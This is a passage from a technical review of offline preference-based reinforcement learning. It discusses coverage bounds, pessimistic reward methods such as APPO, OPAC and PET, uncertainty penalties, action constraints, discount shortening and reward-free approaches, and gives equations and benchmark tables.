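$$C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ stands for the effective size of the reward class, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, and $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. As in Ren and Xie's analysis, lopsided comparisons make this factor enormous, and here the number of comparisons needed grows with its square.

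Coverage of whole trajectories is a demanding requirement. In the worst case, $C$ is the square root of the largest ratio between how often the target policy produces a trajectory and how often that trajectory appears in the data. If the target policy takes recorded actions twice as often as they appear in the data at each step, this ratio can reach $2^H$ over $H$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps.

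Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of individual steps is not enough in their setting, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. For example, suppose a controller goes left or right at each of two steps, and the recordings contain only left-left and right-right, in equal numbers. The judge has no preference between them. This fits a reward that gives 1 for left at the first step, 1 for right at the second, and 0 otherwise. It also fits a reward that gives 1 for right at the first step, 1 for left at the second, and 0 otherwise. Left-right is the best sequence under the first reward and the worst under the second. More comparisons of the same kind would never show which sequence to choose, even though each action appears in half the recordings at each step.

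Ren and Xie nevertheless prove a guarantee that needs only step-by-step coverage. They assume that all the recordings come from one policy that picks each action from the current state. In the two-step task, such a policy would sometimes go left-right and sometimes right-left, and the judge's answers would settle the question. Zhan and colleagues allow the two trajectories in a pair to come from different distributions, and allow steps to depend on each other in any way. Real datasets are often closer to that case. For instance, D4RL's medium-expert data mix the output of two policies, so they do not meet Ren and Xie's assumption.

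The coverage requirement also depends on what judges are asked to compare. Zhan and colleagues show that when judges compare two actions in the same state by their best long-run value, the learner can simply take the action with the highest estimated advantage. Step-by-step coverage is then sufficient if near-ties between actions are rare. But the judges must know how well things could turn out after each action, which is hard to tell from a four-second clip.

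When the learner does not know how actions change the state, Zhan and colleagues build a second confidence set for these dynamics and take the minimum over both sets. They acknowledge that finding the max-min policy is computationally hard in general, even with known dynamics. They propose replacing the strict limit on how poorly a reward may fit the comparisons with a penalty for poor fit, and most later methods do something similar.

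### The bound of Tu and colleagues

Tu and colleagues combine the max-min analysis with a bound on errors in value estimation, since an offline learner has to estimate values from its dataset as well. With $N_p$ labelled trajectories of length $H_p$ and $N_o$ unlabelled ones of length $H_o$, their bound on the loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2 L}{N_p}} \;+\; \frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\,\xi}{N_pH_pC_p^\dagger + N_oH_oC_o^\dagger}}.$$

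The term on the left is the error from learning the reward, and it is essentially the result of Zhan and colleagues. $L$ is a logarithmic factor that reflects the size of the reward class, and $c$ is a constant. Only more comparisons reduce this error, so adding unlabelled steps leaves it unchanged.

The term on the right is the error from estimating values. It falls with more recorded steps, whether or not anyone compared them. Each dataset's steps count in proportion to its coverage coefficient $C^\dagger$, which is high when the data resemble the best policy's behaviour. Unlike $C$, $C^\dagger$ is better when it is higher. The factor $\xi$ is again logarithmic, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward of a trajectory.

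The proof assumes that:

- the true reward belongs to the candidate class, and all rewards are bounded;
- both datasets have positive coverage;
- the task is a *linear* decision process, in which $d$ known features determine both the rewards and the transitions linearly;
- the learner uses the least favourable reward in the confidence set.

The resulting numbers are far too large to predict a robot's performance. The locomotion setting uses 2,000 labelled trajectories of 200 steps, a million unlabelled steps and $\gamma = 0.99$. If we assume only 10 features, perfect coverage, $c = 1$ and a 5% chance of failure in $\xi$, the value term alone is about 2,700 times $r_{\max}$, although no policy can lose more than $r_{\max}$ on a trajectory.

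The last assumption matters most here, because the method that Tu and colleagues tested does not satisfy it, so the theorem does not explain the method's scores. The method averages the normalised rewards of three models and never computes the pessimistic reward. They say so in their appendix, explaining that a pessimistic reward has to be found together with the policy and that a confidence set is difficult to construct for neural networks. They add that most earlier preference-based methods have the same gap, and leave joint optimisation of reward and policy to future work.

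Tu and colleagues also take the theorem as a reason to stay close to recorded trajectories. They base this on a condition that the policy be a "measurable function" of the preference data. In its usual sense, that condition only means that the data determine the policy, which is also true of an algorithm that stitches trajectories freely. The condition is therefore not a reason to stay close to recorded trajectories, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

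### APPO: a game between policy and reward

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the max-min problem into a game that ordinary gradient training can play. Their method, APPO, fits a reward model $\hat r$ in the usual way. An adversary then looks for a reward that makes the current policy look bad without straying far from $\hat r$:

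$$r^\pi = \arg\min_r \; J_r(\pi) - J_r(\mu) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left|\left[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\right]-\left[\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\right]\right|.$$

The policy improves against that reward, the adversary responds, and the two steps repeat. The penalty compares pairs of recorded trajectories from the unlabelled dataset, so it needs no extra human answers. Adding a constant to all returns does not change it. Kang and Oh chose it over the ordinary preference loss because using that loss in the game without a suitable multiplier does not give their guarantee.

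In the six-state example, if a policy takes 1-4-5, an adversary can lower the reward for the step from 4 to 5. This lowers the policy's total reward by the same amount, but raises the penalty only for pairs in which exactly one recording is 2-4-5.

Evaluating $J_r(\pi)$ would normally require new trajectories from the policy. Kang and Oh avoid this by letting the adversary choose a value function instead of a reward. Any value function implies a reward, namely the value of a step minus the discounted value of the next state. In the practical version, the value network minimises

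$$\lambda'\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left|D(\sigma)-D(\sigma')\right|,$$

$$D(\sigma)=\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\sigma}\left[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')-\hat r(s,a)\right].$$

The left-hand term lowers the value of the policy's actions and raises that of recorded ones, much as CQL's penalty does. APPO differs from CQL in its use of $D$, the sum of the temporal-difference errors over a segment. CQL minimizes the error at every step, which treats each label as correct. APPO only pushes two segments toward the same total error, so the network can move reward between steps within a segment without penalty. This suits labels that came from judgements of whole segments.

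The guarantee still depends on coverage of whole trajectories. For a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, the required number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as with the method of Zhan and colleagues, but the required number of unlabelled trajectories can grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the shortfall may then take 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories, compared with four times for the uncomputable version.

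The theorem also requires $\lambda$ to exceed the largest trajectory ratio. Kang and Oh set $\lambda' = 0.03$ in their experiments, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 33. A policy that makes each recorded choice 1.2 times as likely as it is in the data can reach a ratio of 95 in 25 steps, so the theorem may well not cover the setting they tested.

For their experiments, Kang and Oh used Meta-World datasets from *Listwise Reward Estimation*, on which policies trained with constant or random rewards fail. A simulated judge compared 25-step segments. These are the percentages of successful trials with 1,000 comparisons, averaged over five training runs:

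| Task | IQL, true rewards | IQL, learned rewards | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 8.5 | 59.0 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 |
| Box-close | 93.4 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Dial-turn | 75.4 | 69.4 | 81.4 |
| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Lever-pull | 98.5 | 89.0 | 77.0 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.5 | 17.4 |
| Sweep-into | 78.8 | 26.0 | 18.2 |

APPO averages 56.1, against 50.8 for IQL with the same kind of reward model. Its lead comes from the two button tasks, where IQL almost always fails, and it scores 70 points below IQL on sweep. With 500 comparisons, the averages are 53.9 and 49.2. Across both dataset sizes, each method scores higher in eight of the 16 cases. Kang and Oh also report similar average ranks among five methods, 2.1 for APPO and 2.3 for IQL.

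APPO's wins are hard to attribute to its pessimism about the reward. It scored higher on dial-turn and the walled button task than IQL did with true rewards, so its policy learning method probably suits those tasks better. Training APPO's policy learner on true rewards would separate this advantage from any benefit of how APPO handles reward errors.

### OPAC: fitting the reward and the critic together

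APPO stays close to a single fitted reward model, so a large error in that model's segment totals also shapes the game. Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, goes back to the comparisons in every round. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, it chooses a value function (the *critic*) $f$ and a reward $r$ together:

$$(f_k,r_k)=\arg\min_{f,r}\;\mathcal{L}(\pi_k,f)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{BE}}(\pi_k,r,f)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{Pref}}(r).$$

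The three parts do different jobs:

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the average value of the policy's actions minus that of the recorded actions, summed over time steps. Minimising it makes the policy look as poor as possible relative to the data.
- $\mathcal{L}^{\text{BE}}$ penalises a critic whose values are inconsistent with the reward $r$ and the recorded transitions. It subtracts the error that even the best available predictor would make, so that random transitions do not count against the critic.
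- $\mathcal{L}^{\text{Pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, which keeps $r$ faithful to the judge's answers.

The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic still rates highly:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{f_k(s,a)/\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 10$, if one action is worth 1 more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by about 10% each round. After $K$ rounds, OPAC returns a mixture of the $K$ policies, which picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

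No reward needs to be fixed in advance, and the worst plausible reward can change with the policy, but the proof requires strong assumptions about the function classes. The true reward must be among the candidates, and the critic class must be able to represent, at least approximately, both the value of a policy and the one-step update of any critic under any candidate reward. The requirement on one-step updates, called *completeness*, is demanding because it covers wrong rewards as well as the true one.

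The guarantee also assumes that each round finds the joint minimum exactly, and its simplest form requires at least as many rounds as there are comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, OPAC would have to solve exactly, at least 2,000 times, a problem that neural-network training solves only approximately. Ren and Xie's contribution is theoretical, so it is still unknown how well an approximate OPAC would control a robot.

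### A pessimistic reward model for language models

In language modelling, the search for a policy's worst case is cheaper, because a model can write many answers to a prompt and a reward model can score them at once. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use this to make the reward model itself pessimistic before any policy training. Their method, PET, solves

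$$\min_r\;\max_\pi\;\left[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the preference loss and $\pi$ ranges over best-of-$n$ selection with different reward models. For a given reward, the best such policy is simply the one that selects with that reward, so PET does not have to train an opponent. Each update works as follows:

1. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest.
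2. Training lowers that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference model.
3. The same update penalises any loss of accuracy on the preference dataset.

If the comparisons don't support an answer's high score, that score can be lowered with little effect on the preference loss. Lowering a well-supported score increases the loss because the reward model then predicts the human choices less accurately.

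Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarisation with models of 1 billion parameters and $n = 64$. A larger language model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. They trained policies with PPO, with and without the usual penalty on KL divergence from the reference model:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2 | 192.6 |
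| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic reward did not. This is good evidence that PET removed many of the errors that PPO would otherwise exploit. It also shows that a policy can move far from the reference model and still write good summaries. However, PET barely improved summary quality over the standard recipe, since 40.8% and 40.2% are practically the same.

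The gain was clearer with best-of-$n$ selection. With 64 candidate summaries, those selected by the pessimistic reward won 39.2% of the time and those selected by the ordinary reward won 32.0%, although the gap narrowed to 2.6 points with 128 candidates. Another task was to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, and the model that generated the preference labels also supplied the true score. PPO on the pessimistic reward scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO, the best competing method, and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

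Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ selection with the reward that solves their problem does about as well as any other best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover. That result does not extend to PPO, and fixing the reward before training the policy is risky. In the six-state example, if weighted averages of the two candidate rewards are allowed, the average that keeps the best achievable gain lowest gives a weight of one third to the true rewards and two thirds to the labels. Under this pessimistic reward, paths 1-3-5 and 1-4-5 tie with a gain of 0.67. A policy trained to maximise it could therefore take the bad path every time, whereas the max-min mixture takes it in one episode out of three.

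PET would also be difficult to transfer to offline robot learning because it relies on fresh answers to find out which mistakes a policy would exploit. The equivalent for a robot would be fresh trajectories from a new policy, which require the real robot, a simulator, or a learned dynamics model that has its own errors.

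## Variance penalties, shorter horizons and methods without a reward model

Searching for the worst plausible reward takes a lot of computation, and the versions that run on neural networks meet few of the conditions that the guarantees require. Several common responses to reward bias need less computation. A learner can subtract a penalty where reward models disagree, keep the policy close to recorded actions, or give less weight to what follows an uncertain step. It can also train the policy on the preference comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

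### Subtracting the disagreement

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method called Sim-OPRL that trains two ensembles. One consists of reward models fitted to the comparisons. The other consists of transition models, which learn from the recordings to predict the next state. The policy then practises inside this learned simulator and maximises the sum of

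$$\bar r(s,a) - \lambda_R\,g(s,a) - \lambda_T\,h(s,a), \qquad g(s,a)=\max_i \hat r_i(s,a)-\min_i \hat r_i(s,a).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the reward models' average label, and $g$ is the gap between their highest and lowest labels. The term $h$ measures disagreement among the transition models in a similar way, and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties.

Pace and colleagues prove that this objective never exceeds the policy's true value if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, meaning that each penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against. An error shared by the ensemble members breaks that assumption. In the earlier four-action example, the members gave action D labels of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, although its true reward was 1. The highest and lowest labels differ by only 1, but their average is 4 too high, so $\lambda_R$ must be at least 4 to bring D down to its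 true reward. With $\lambda_R = 4$, action C would get a reward of −13, although its labels of 1, 3 and 5 average to its true reward of 3.

The gap is in the same units as the reward, so doubling every label doubles the penalty, whereas a variance penalty would quadruple. But the gap tends to widen as the ensemble grows. With independent, normally distributed errors, it averages 1.7 standard deviations for three members and 3.1 for ten, so the same $\lambda_R$ penalises more in a larger ensemble. The gap also counts arbitrary offsets between members as disagreement. If two members differ only by a constant of 0.7, the penalty is $0.7\lambda_R$ at every step. In Hopper, where falling over ends the episode, this can favour policies that fall early.

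The theoretical version of Sim-OPRL measures disagreement about whole trajectories, while the practical version adds up the gaps at individual steps. Suppose one reward model gives 5 to a crouch and −3 to the jump that always follows, and another gives 0 and 2. Both totals are 2, so the disagreement about the whole trajectory is zero. But the gap at each step is 5, so with $\lambda_R = 1$ the penalties add up to 10 and lower the total from 2 to −8. The step-level penalty would stop a policy from crouching repeatedly to collect an overrated reward, but it would also discourage a good jump.

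Sim-OPRL favours disagreement between reward models, rather than penalising it, when it chooses questions. It finds a good policy for each reward model, simulates those policies, and selects for comparison the two simulated clips on which the reward models' predictions differ most. On HalfCheetah-random, it needed about 50 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best normalised return, while choosing recorded trajectories by disagreement took 71. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the figures were 225 and 642.

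These savings come from asking better questions, so they are not evidence for the reward penalty. On a small artificial task, removing pessimism from the final policy lowered its return, but Pace and colleagues attribute the drop to a state that the recorded data do not show how to reach, a problem the transition penalty guards against.

Provable Data Sharing, which Hu, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, also lowers learned rewards where they are uncertain. It needs no simulator, because an ordinary offline algorithm can learn from the penalised labels. In outline, the label becomes

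$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - k\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty about the reward and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hu and colleagues designed the method for datasets in which some recordings carry numerical rewards. It relies on the same assumption as Sim-OPRL, that the penalty covers the error.

*OPRIDE* applied a variance penalty to rewards learned from only ten comparisons. Across ten Meta-World tasks, adding the penalty to a transformer reward model lowered the average score from 31 to 25, although the score rose from 4.9 to 37.3 on plate-slide and fell from 74.8 to 3.4 on push-wall. With human comparisons, the penalty lowered the score in four of five Atari games, but by little more than the variation between runs. The penalty may hurt because ten comparisons leave the reward uncertain almost everywhere, so it distorts good labels along with bad ones.

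### Keeping the policy near recorded actions

A limit on actions does not require any estimate of disagreement. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, fit one reward model and one policy $\pi_b$ that imitates the recordings. Their method, PRC, then lets the final policy choose only

$$a = \pi_b(s) + \delta, \qquad -r \le \delta_j \le r,$$

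for each component $j$ of the action, clipped to the range the robot can execute. If the imitation policy chooses a torque of 0.3 and $r$ is 0.2, the final policy can use any torque from 0.1 to 0.5.

PRC assumes that learned rewards are reliable near the recorded behaviour and that the recorded actions cluster around a single centre. If half the recordings use a torque of −0.8 and half use 0.8, the imitation policy may settle near 0, and the permitted range would then contain neither recorded action.

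In its general form, the rule keeps every action that the imitation policy takes with probability at least $p$. In the six-state example, one of the three recordings that reach state 4 continues to state 5. Setting $p = 0.4$ therefore forbids this overrated step, and the policy correctly takes 1-3-5 from state 1. But from state 2, the same limit rules out 2-4-5, truly worth 4.5, and leaves 2-4-6, worth 3.5. With $p = 0.3$, the limit forbids nothing and the policy takes the bad path.

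Averaged over the nine locomotion datasets, PRC scored 74.4, compared with 65.3 for IQL with the same reward model and 81.2 for IQL with true rewards. Two other policies that started from imitation and trained on the same learned reward scored 58.9 with a KL penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour and 57.9 without one. On some datasets, these two policies' learned and true rewards moved in opposite directions during training, while PRC's rose together in the examples shown. A high enough learned reward can outweigh a KL penalty but cannot move the policy outside a fixed range.

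The conditions were much easier than usual, though. Xu, Suresh and colleagues used a million comparisons from a simulated judge, 500 times as many as Yuan and colleagues collected per task, and they report the best policy from any point in training. The policy also trained by interacting with the real simulator, so only the rewards were learned. The journal version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), describes this step as online reinforcement learning. The results support limiting a policy's actions when it can practise in the simulator, but they do not show how well the limit works with recorded data alone.

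### Discounting what follows an uncertain step

*OPRIDE* leaves the labels alone and shortens the horizon instead. In each training batch, it ranks the steps by how much its value networks $Q_i$ (one per reward model) disagree, and lowers the discount factor for the most uncertain steps:

$$\hat\gamma(s,a) = \begin{cases} \gamma_{\text{small}} & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_i\,Q_i(s,a) \text{ is in the top } m\% \text{ of the batch,}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

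The value target for a flagged step is then $r + \gamma_{\text{small}}V(s')$. The experiments use two members, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma_{\text{small}} = 0.7$ and $m = 30$. *OPRIDE* recommends setting $\gamma_{\text{small}}$ between 0.7 and 0.8.

For example, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds $0.99^{10} = 0.90$ to the present value if the discount factor is 0.99 at every step. It adds only 0.06 if the factor is 0.75, the middle of that range, at every step. If the rule flags three of the ten steps, so that 0.75 applies to those three and 0.99 to the rest, the reward adds 0.39.

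In the six-state example, flagging the step from state 1 to state 4 reduces the value of the bad path from 4.5 to $1.5 + 0.75 \times 3 = 3.75$. The good path is worth 4, so the policy avoids the mistake. Flagging only the overrated step from state 4 to state 5 would change nothing, because the rule leaves a step's own label intact and no reward follows that step. The rule also works only if the value networks disagree. If both reward models label the last step 3, their labels give no particular reason to flag the step before it.

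The threshold is relative, so the rule flags 30% of each batch however much the networks disagree. *OPRIDE* also tested a smooth version that divides $\gamma$ by a multiple of the variance whenever that multiple exceeds 1. Each version averaged about 84 over seven tasks.

A lower discount factor is pessimistic only when future values are positive. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.7 reduces a future value of 100 from 99 to 70, but it raises a future value of −100 from −99 to −70, which makes an uncertain bad future look better. The theory in *OPRIDE* assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the problem does not arise there. It could arise with learned labels, whose offset is arbitrary, or with labels normalised to a mean of zero.

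Offsets can also change which steps the rule flags. With two value networks, the variance depends only on the size of the gap between them. Suppose the gaps at three steps are −4, 0 and 3, so the first step looks most uncertain. Adding 0.5 to every label from one reward model can raise all three gaps by 50, to 46, 50 and 53. The third step then looks most uncertain, even though the reward model fits the comparisons equally well with or without the offset.

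*OPRIDE* compares the discount rule with the reward penalty from Provable Data Sharing. In these runs, every method learned from ten randomly chosen comparisons:

| Task | No correction | Reward penalty | Lower discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 |
| Button-press-wall | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Door-close | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 |
| Faucet-close | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 |
| Peg-insert-side | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
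| Reach | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Sweep | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 |

The lower discount clearly helped on four tasks and made little difference on the rest. On peg-insert-side, neither correction helped. *OPRIDE* also reports a much wider gap between the two corrections, but that comparison used random questions for the penalty and deliberately chosen ones for the lower discount.

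The runs with the smaller discount also average the labels of two reward models. The ablation has no run that averages labels with an ordinary discount, so averaging may account for part of the gain. A sweep of $\gamma_{\text{small}}$ gives better evidence that the discount itself matters. Over four tasks with chosen questions, the average score was 71 at $\gamma_{\text{small}} = 0.95$, 85 at 0.7 and 74 at 0.5. Flagging 10% or 50% of the steps instead of 30% also lowered the average by more than 10 points. A team without the true rewards could not compute these scores to tune either setting.

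The rule's drawback is that it discounts correct distant rewards along with wrong ones. A policy choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after ten steps will wait if the discount factor is 0.99, because the later reward is worth 9.0. If the factor is 0.75 at every step, the later reward is worth 0.56, so the policy takes the 1. If three steps in ten have a factor of 0.7 and the rest have 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.001% of its value, compared with 37% if every step has a factor of 0.99.

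This should be a serious problem in AntMaze, where the only true reward is at the goal. Yet *OPRIDE* averages 56.8 there, against 50.4 for the transformer baseline. Its better questions may explain the gain. The learned reward may also rise on the way to the goal, which would give the policy nearer rewards to follow.

### Training a policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), which An, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a policy without step rewards. It trains a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then uses the predictions to label more pairs. It scores a policy by how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones in each segment. Training moves the policy closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one.

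DPPO does not estimate values by bootstrapping, so an overrated step in one recording cannot raise the value of another. But it still learns from judgements of whole segments, so a stumble in a preferred segment pushes the policy towards stumbling.

Contrastive preference learning (CPL), published by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues in 2024, assumes that people judge how close each action is to the best one available, instead of how much reward a segment collects. For a policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, this quality is proportional to the logarithm of the action's probability. CPL can therefore put the policy where the Bradley–Terry model would have a reward:

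$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-) - \alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)\right)}.$$

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected segments, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 1$ and one-step segments, a policy that gives the preferred action a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2 predicts the judge's choice with probability 0.67.

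Because action probabilities must sum to 1 in each state, no arbitrary constant remains. But the assumption about judges may be wrong. Suppose two clips each show a robot moving as well as possible, one starting at full speed and the other from a standstill. Someone who judges by distance covered will prefer the first clip, while CPL's model predicts that either clip is equally likely to be preferred.

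*OPRIDE* compares CPL with other methods on ten Meta-World tasks, again with ten comparisons each. CPL averaged 56.6 and inverse preference learning, which also has no separate reward model, averaged 55.9, while the transformer reward model averaged 31.5. But LiRE, which fits a reward model to ranked lists of segments, averaged 60.5, and the full *OPRIDE* method averaged 67.3. Reward models can therefore do at least as well as methods without one when the comparisons are more informative.

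### Forward-backward representations

Yang and colleagues start by learning how the robot can move, before they use any preferences. They estimate the *successor measure*, the discounted number of times a policy will visit each state and action after a given start. Multiplying those visits by any reward function and adding up the results gives the policy's value. The method approximates the successor measure with two networks:

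$$M(s,a;\,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a').$$

The forward network $F$ describes where the robot goes from a starting point, and the backward network $B$ describes the places it can reach. The vector $z$, typically a few hundred numbers, specifies a task. Pretraining uses many random values of $z$ and only the unlabelled dataset. If the true rewards were available, $z$ would be the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the data, and the value of an action would be $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

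With preferences, the method searches for the $z$ that best predicts the answers. It averages $B$ over each segment and compares the result with $z$ by cosine similarity:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{\cos(z,B(\sigma^+))}}{e^{\cos(z,B(\sigma^+))}+e^{\cos(z,B(\sigma^-))}}.$$

The full method then fine-tunes both networks and the policy around the chosen task while it continues to adjust $z$.

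Yang and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 comparisons each, using recordings from a program that explored without a task. These are average returns over the four tasks for each body, with 1,000 the highest possible:

| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped | Point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 202 | 242 | 309 | 16 |
| LiRE | 313 | 233 | 379 | 102 |
| Shin and colleagues' method | 276 | 254 | 631 | 338 |
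| Forward-backward, search only | 424 | 533 | 663 | 69 |
| Forward-backward, fine-tuned | 622 | 763 | 847 | 571 |

The fine-tuned method scored highest by a wide margin on all four bodies, while DPPO was last on three and next to last on the other. On the quadruped, in a related setting that drew all comparisons from 400 segments, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the return by only about 10%. Results still depended on how well the recordings covered the task. The point mass had to reach a corner of its area, and for the bottom right corner, which the recordings rarely visit, the fine-tuned method scored 6 and Shin and colleagues' method scored 53.

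The methods' results were closer to each other with human comparisons. On Adroit's pen task, the forward-backward method scored 70.2 on the human dataset and 89.0 on the cloned one, while DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1. On a Meta-World button task, the forward-backward method succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% for LiRE and 50.4% for DPPO.

Another experiment used the same pretraining and fine-tuning but added an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. This version scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on the quadruped. These scores are well below the full method's but above those of every competitor without the pretraining. Pretraining on the unlabelled recordings therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and it can help a policy with or without a separate reward model.

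### The reward that remains

Methods without a reward network still use a reward implicitly. Yang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each $z$ corresponds to exactly one reward function, a weighted sum of the features in $B$. During the search stage, the comparisons adjust a few hundred numbers instead of the roughly 70,000 weights of a standard reward model, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Because two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, the predicted probability never exceeds 0.88, and training cannot keep widening the margin as it can with an ordinary reward model. But a feature that always appears alongside good behaviour in the comparisons can still receive too much weight.

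Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has an implicit reward, which it over-optimises in language models. Barla and colleagues trace the problem to DPO ignoring uncertainty. If two answers have nearly the same estimated reward but one estimate is much less certain, DPO favours whichever estimate is slightly higher. They add that the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, because it only loosely tracks the quality of new answers. Their theory also indicates that DPO needs data covering every policy it could choose, whereas a pessimistic method needs data covering only a good one.

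CPL has a similar weakness. Suppose there are three actions, and the comparisons show that the first is better than the second but never include the third. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 predict the answers exactly as well as 0.04, 0.02 and 0.94, because only the ratio of the first two matters. But the second policy nearly always takes the third action, which nobody judged. Practical versions add imitation or other constraints to prevent this, which brings back a form of pessimism about unfamiliar actions.

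### When more conservatism does not help

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative offline training can make later online training worse. They used DPO to train three versions of a language model, with increasingly strong penalties for departing from its starting behaviour ($\beta$ = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38). They then trained each version online to maximise the average score of three reward models on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the learned reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded the similarly scaled share of correct answers. It was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the three versions, from least to most conservative.

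The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The parameter $\beta$ also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the versions differed in both stages. The gap between learned and true performance was negative for most of training, which means true performance had improved more on this scale. It reached about −3 million in the least conservative run. The scaling divides by the starting value plus about 0.0000001, so a run that began with no correct answers and later got 36% right would produce a gap of that size.

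The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes answers less varied and so easier to push into regions where the reward models are inaccurate. But their measure of variety was almost the same in all three versions, and their derivation implies that variety should increase with $\beta$. The study is a reason to test conservative policies again before further online training, but it does not show that conservatism makes biased labels more harmful when all the learning is offline.

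*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that learning can succeed without a penalty. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on recorded data with numerical rewards. It simulates each trajectory with one randomly chosen model and trains a policy with memory to do well on average. A simulation stops early if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, but disagreement never lowers the reward.

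For example, a learner might have to choose between two slot machines when the recordings show only the first, which pays out half the time. A heavily penalised learner always plays the first machine. NEUBAY's policy can try the second and switch to it if it pays more.

On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. It did much worse in AntMaze, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best conservative method that also learns a model of the environment. The right degree of caution depends on the dataset. Adding a mild penalty to NEUBAY's rewards barely changed its locomotion average, at 80.4, and the heaviest penalty lowered it to 57.4. On Hopper-medium, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

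NEUBAY simulates hundreds of steps, but this doesn't contradict the case for shorter horizons because the two approaches address different errors. In a value estimate that uses 256 simulated steps, the uncertain value at the end has a weight of only $0.99^{256} \approx 0.08$, so overestimating it matters little. This helps when the rewards along the way are accurate. If every reward label is too high by $\varepsilon$, the total error is about $100\varepsilon$ regardless of how many steps the method simulates.

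NEUBAY's policy also needs true rewards to adapt. It uses the rewards it has already received, which in the slot-machine example show which choice is better. A robot trained from preferences receives no true reward once deployed. It could use the reward model's predictions instead, but these would carry the same bias. Ni and colleagues show that penalties for unfamiliar actions are not always necessary when the recorded rewards are correct, but they did not test learned reward labels.

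## Tying the policy to recorded trajectories with high returns

Most of the remedies so far change the reward labels or restrict single actions. In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR), by Tu and colleagues, uses whole recorded trajectories. It trains a policy to imitate recorded actions given the return that followed them, as a Decision Transformer does, and uses a value network to shift the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. Decision Transformers are weak at combining parts of different trajectories, which is normally a defect, but Tu and colleagues treat it as a safeguard against wrong labels.

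### What a whole return protects against

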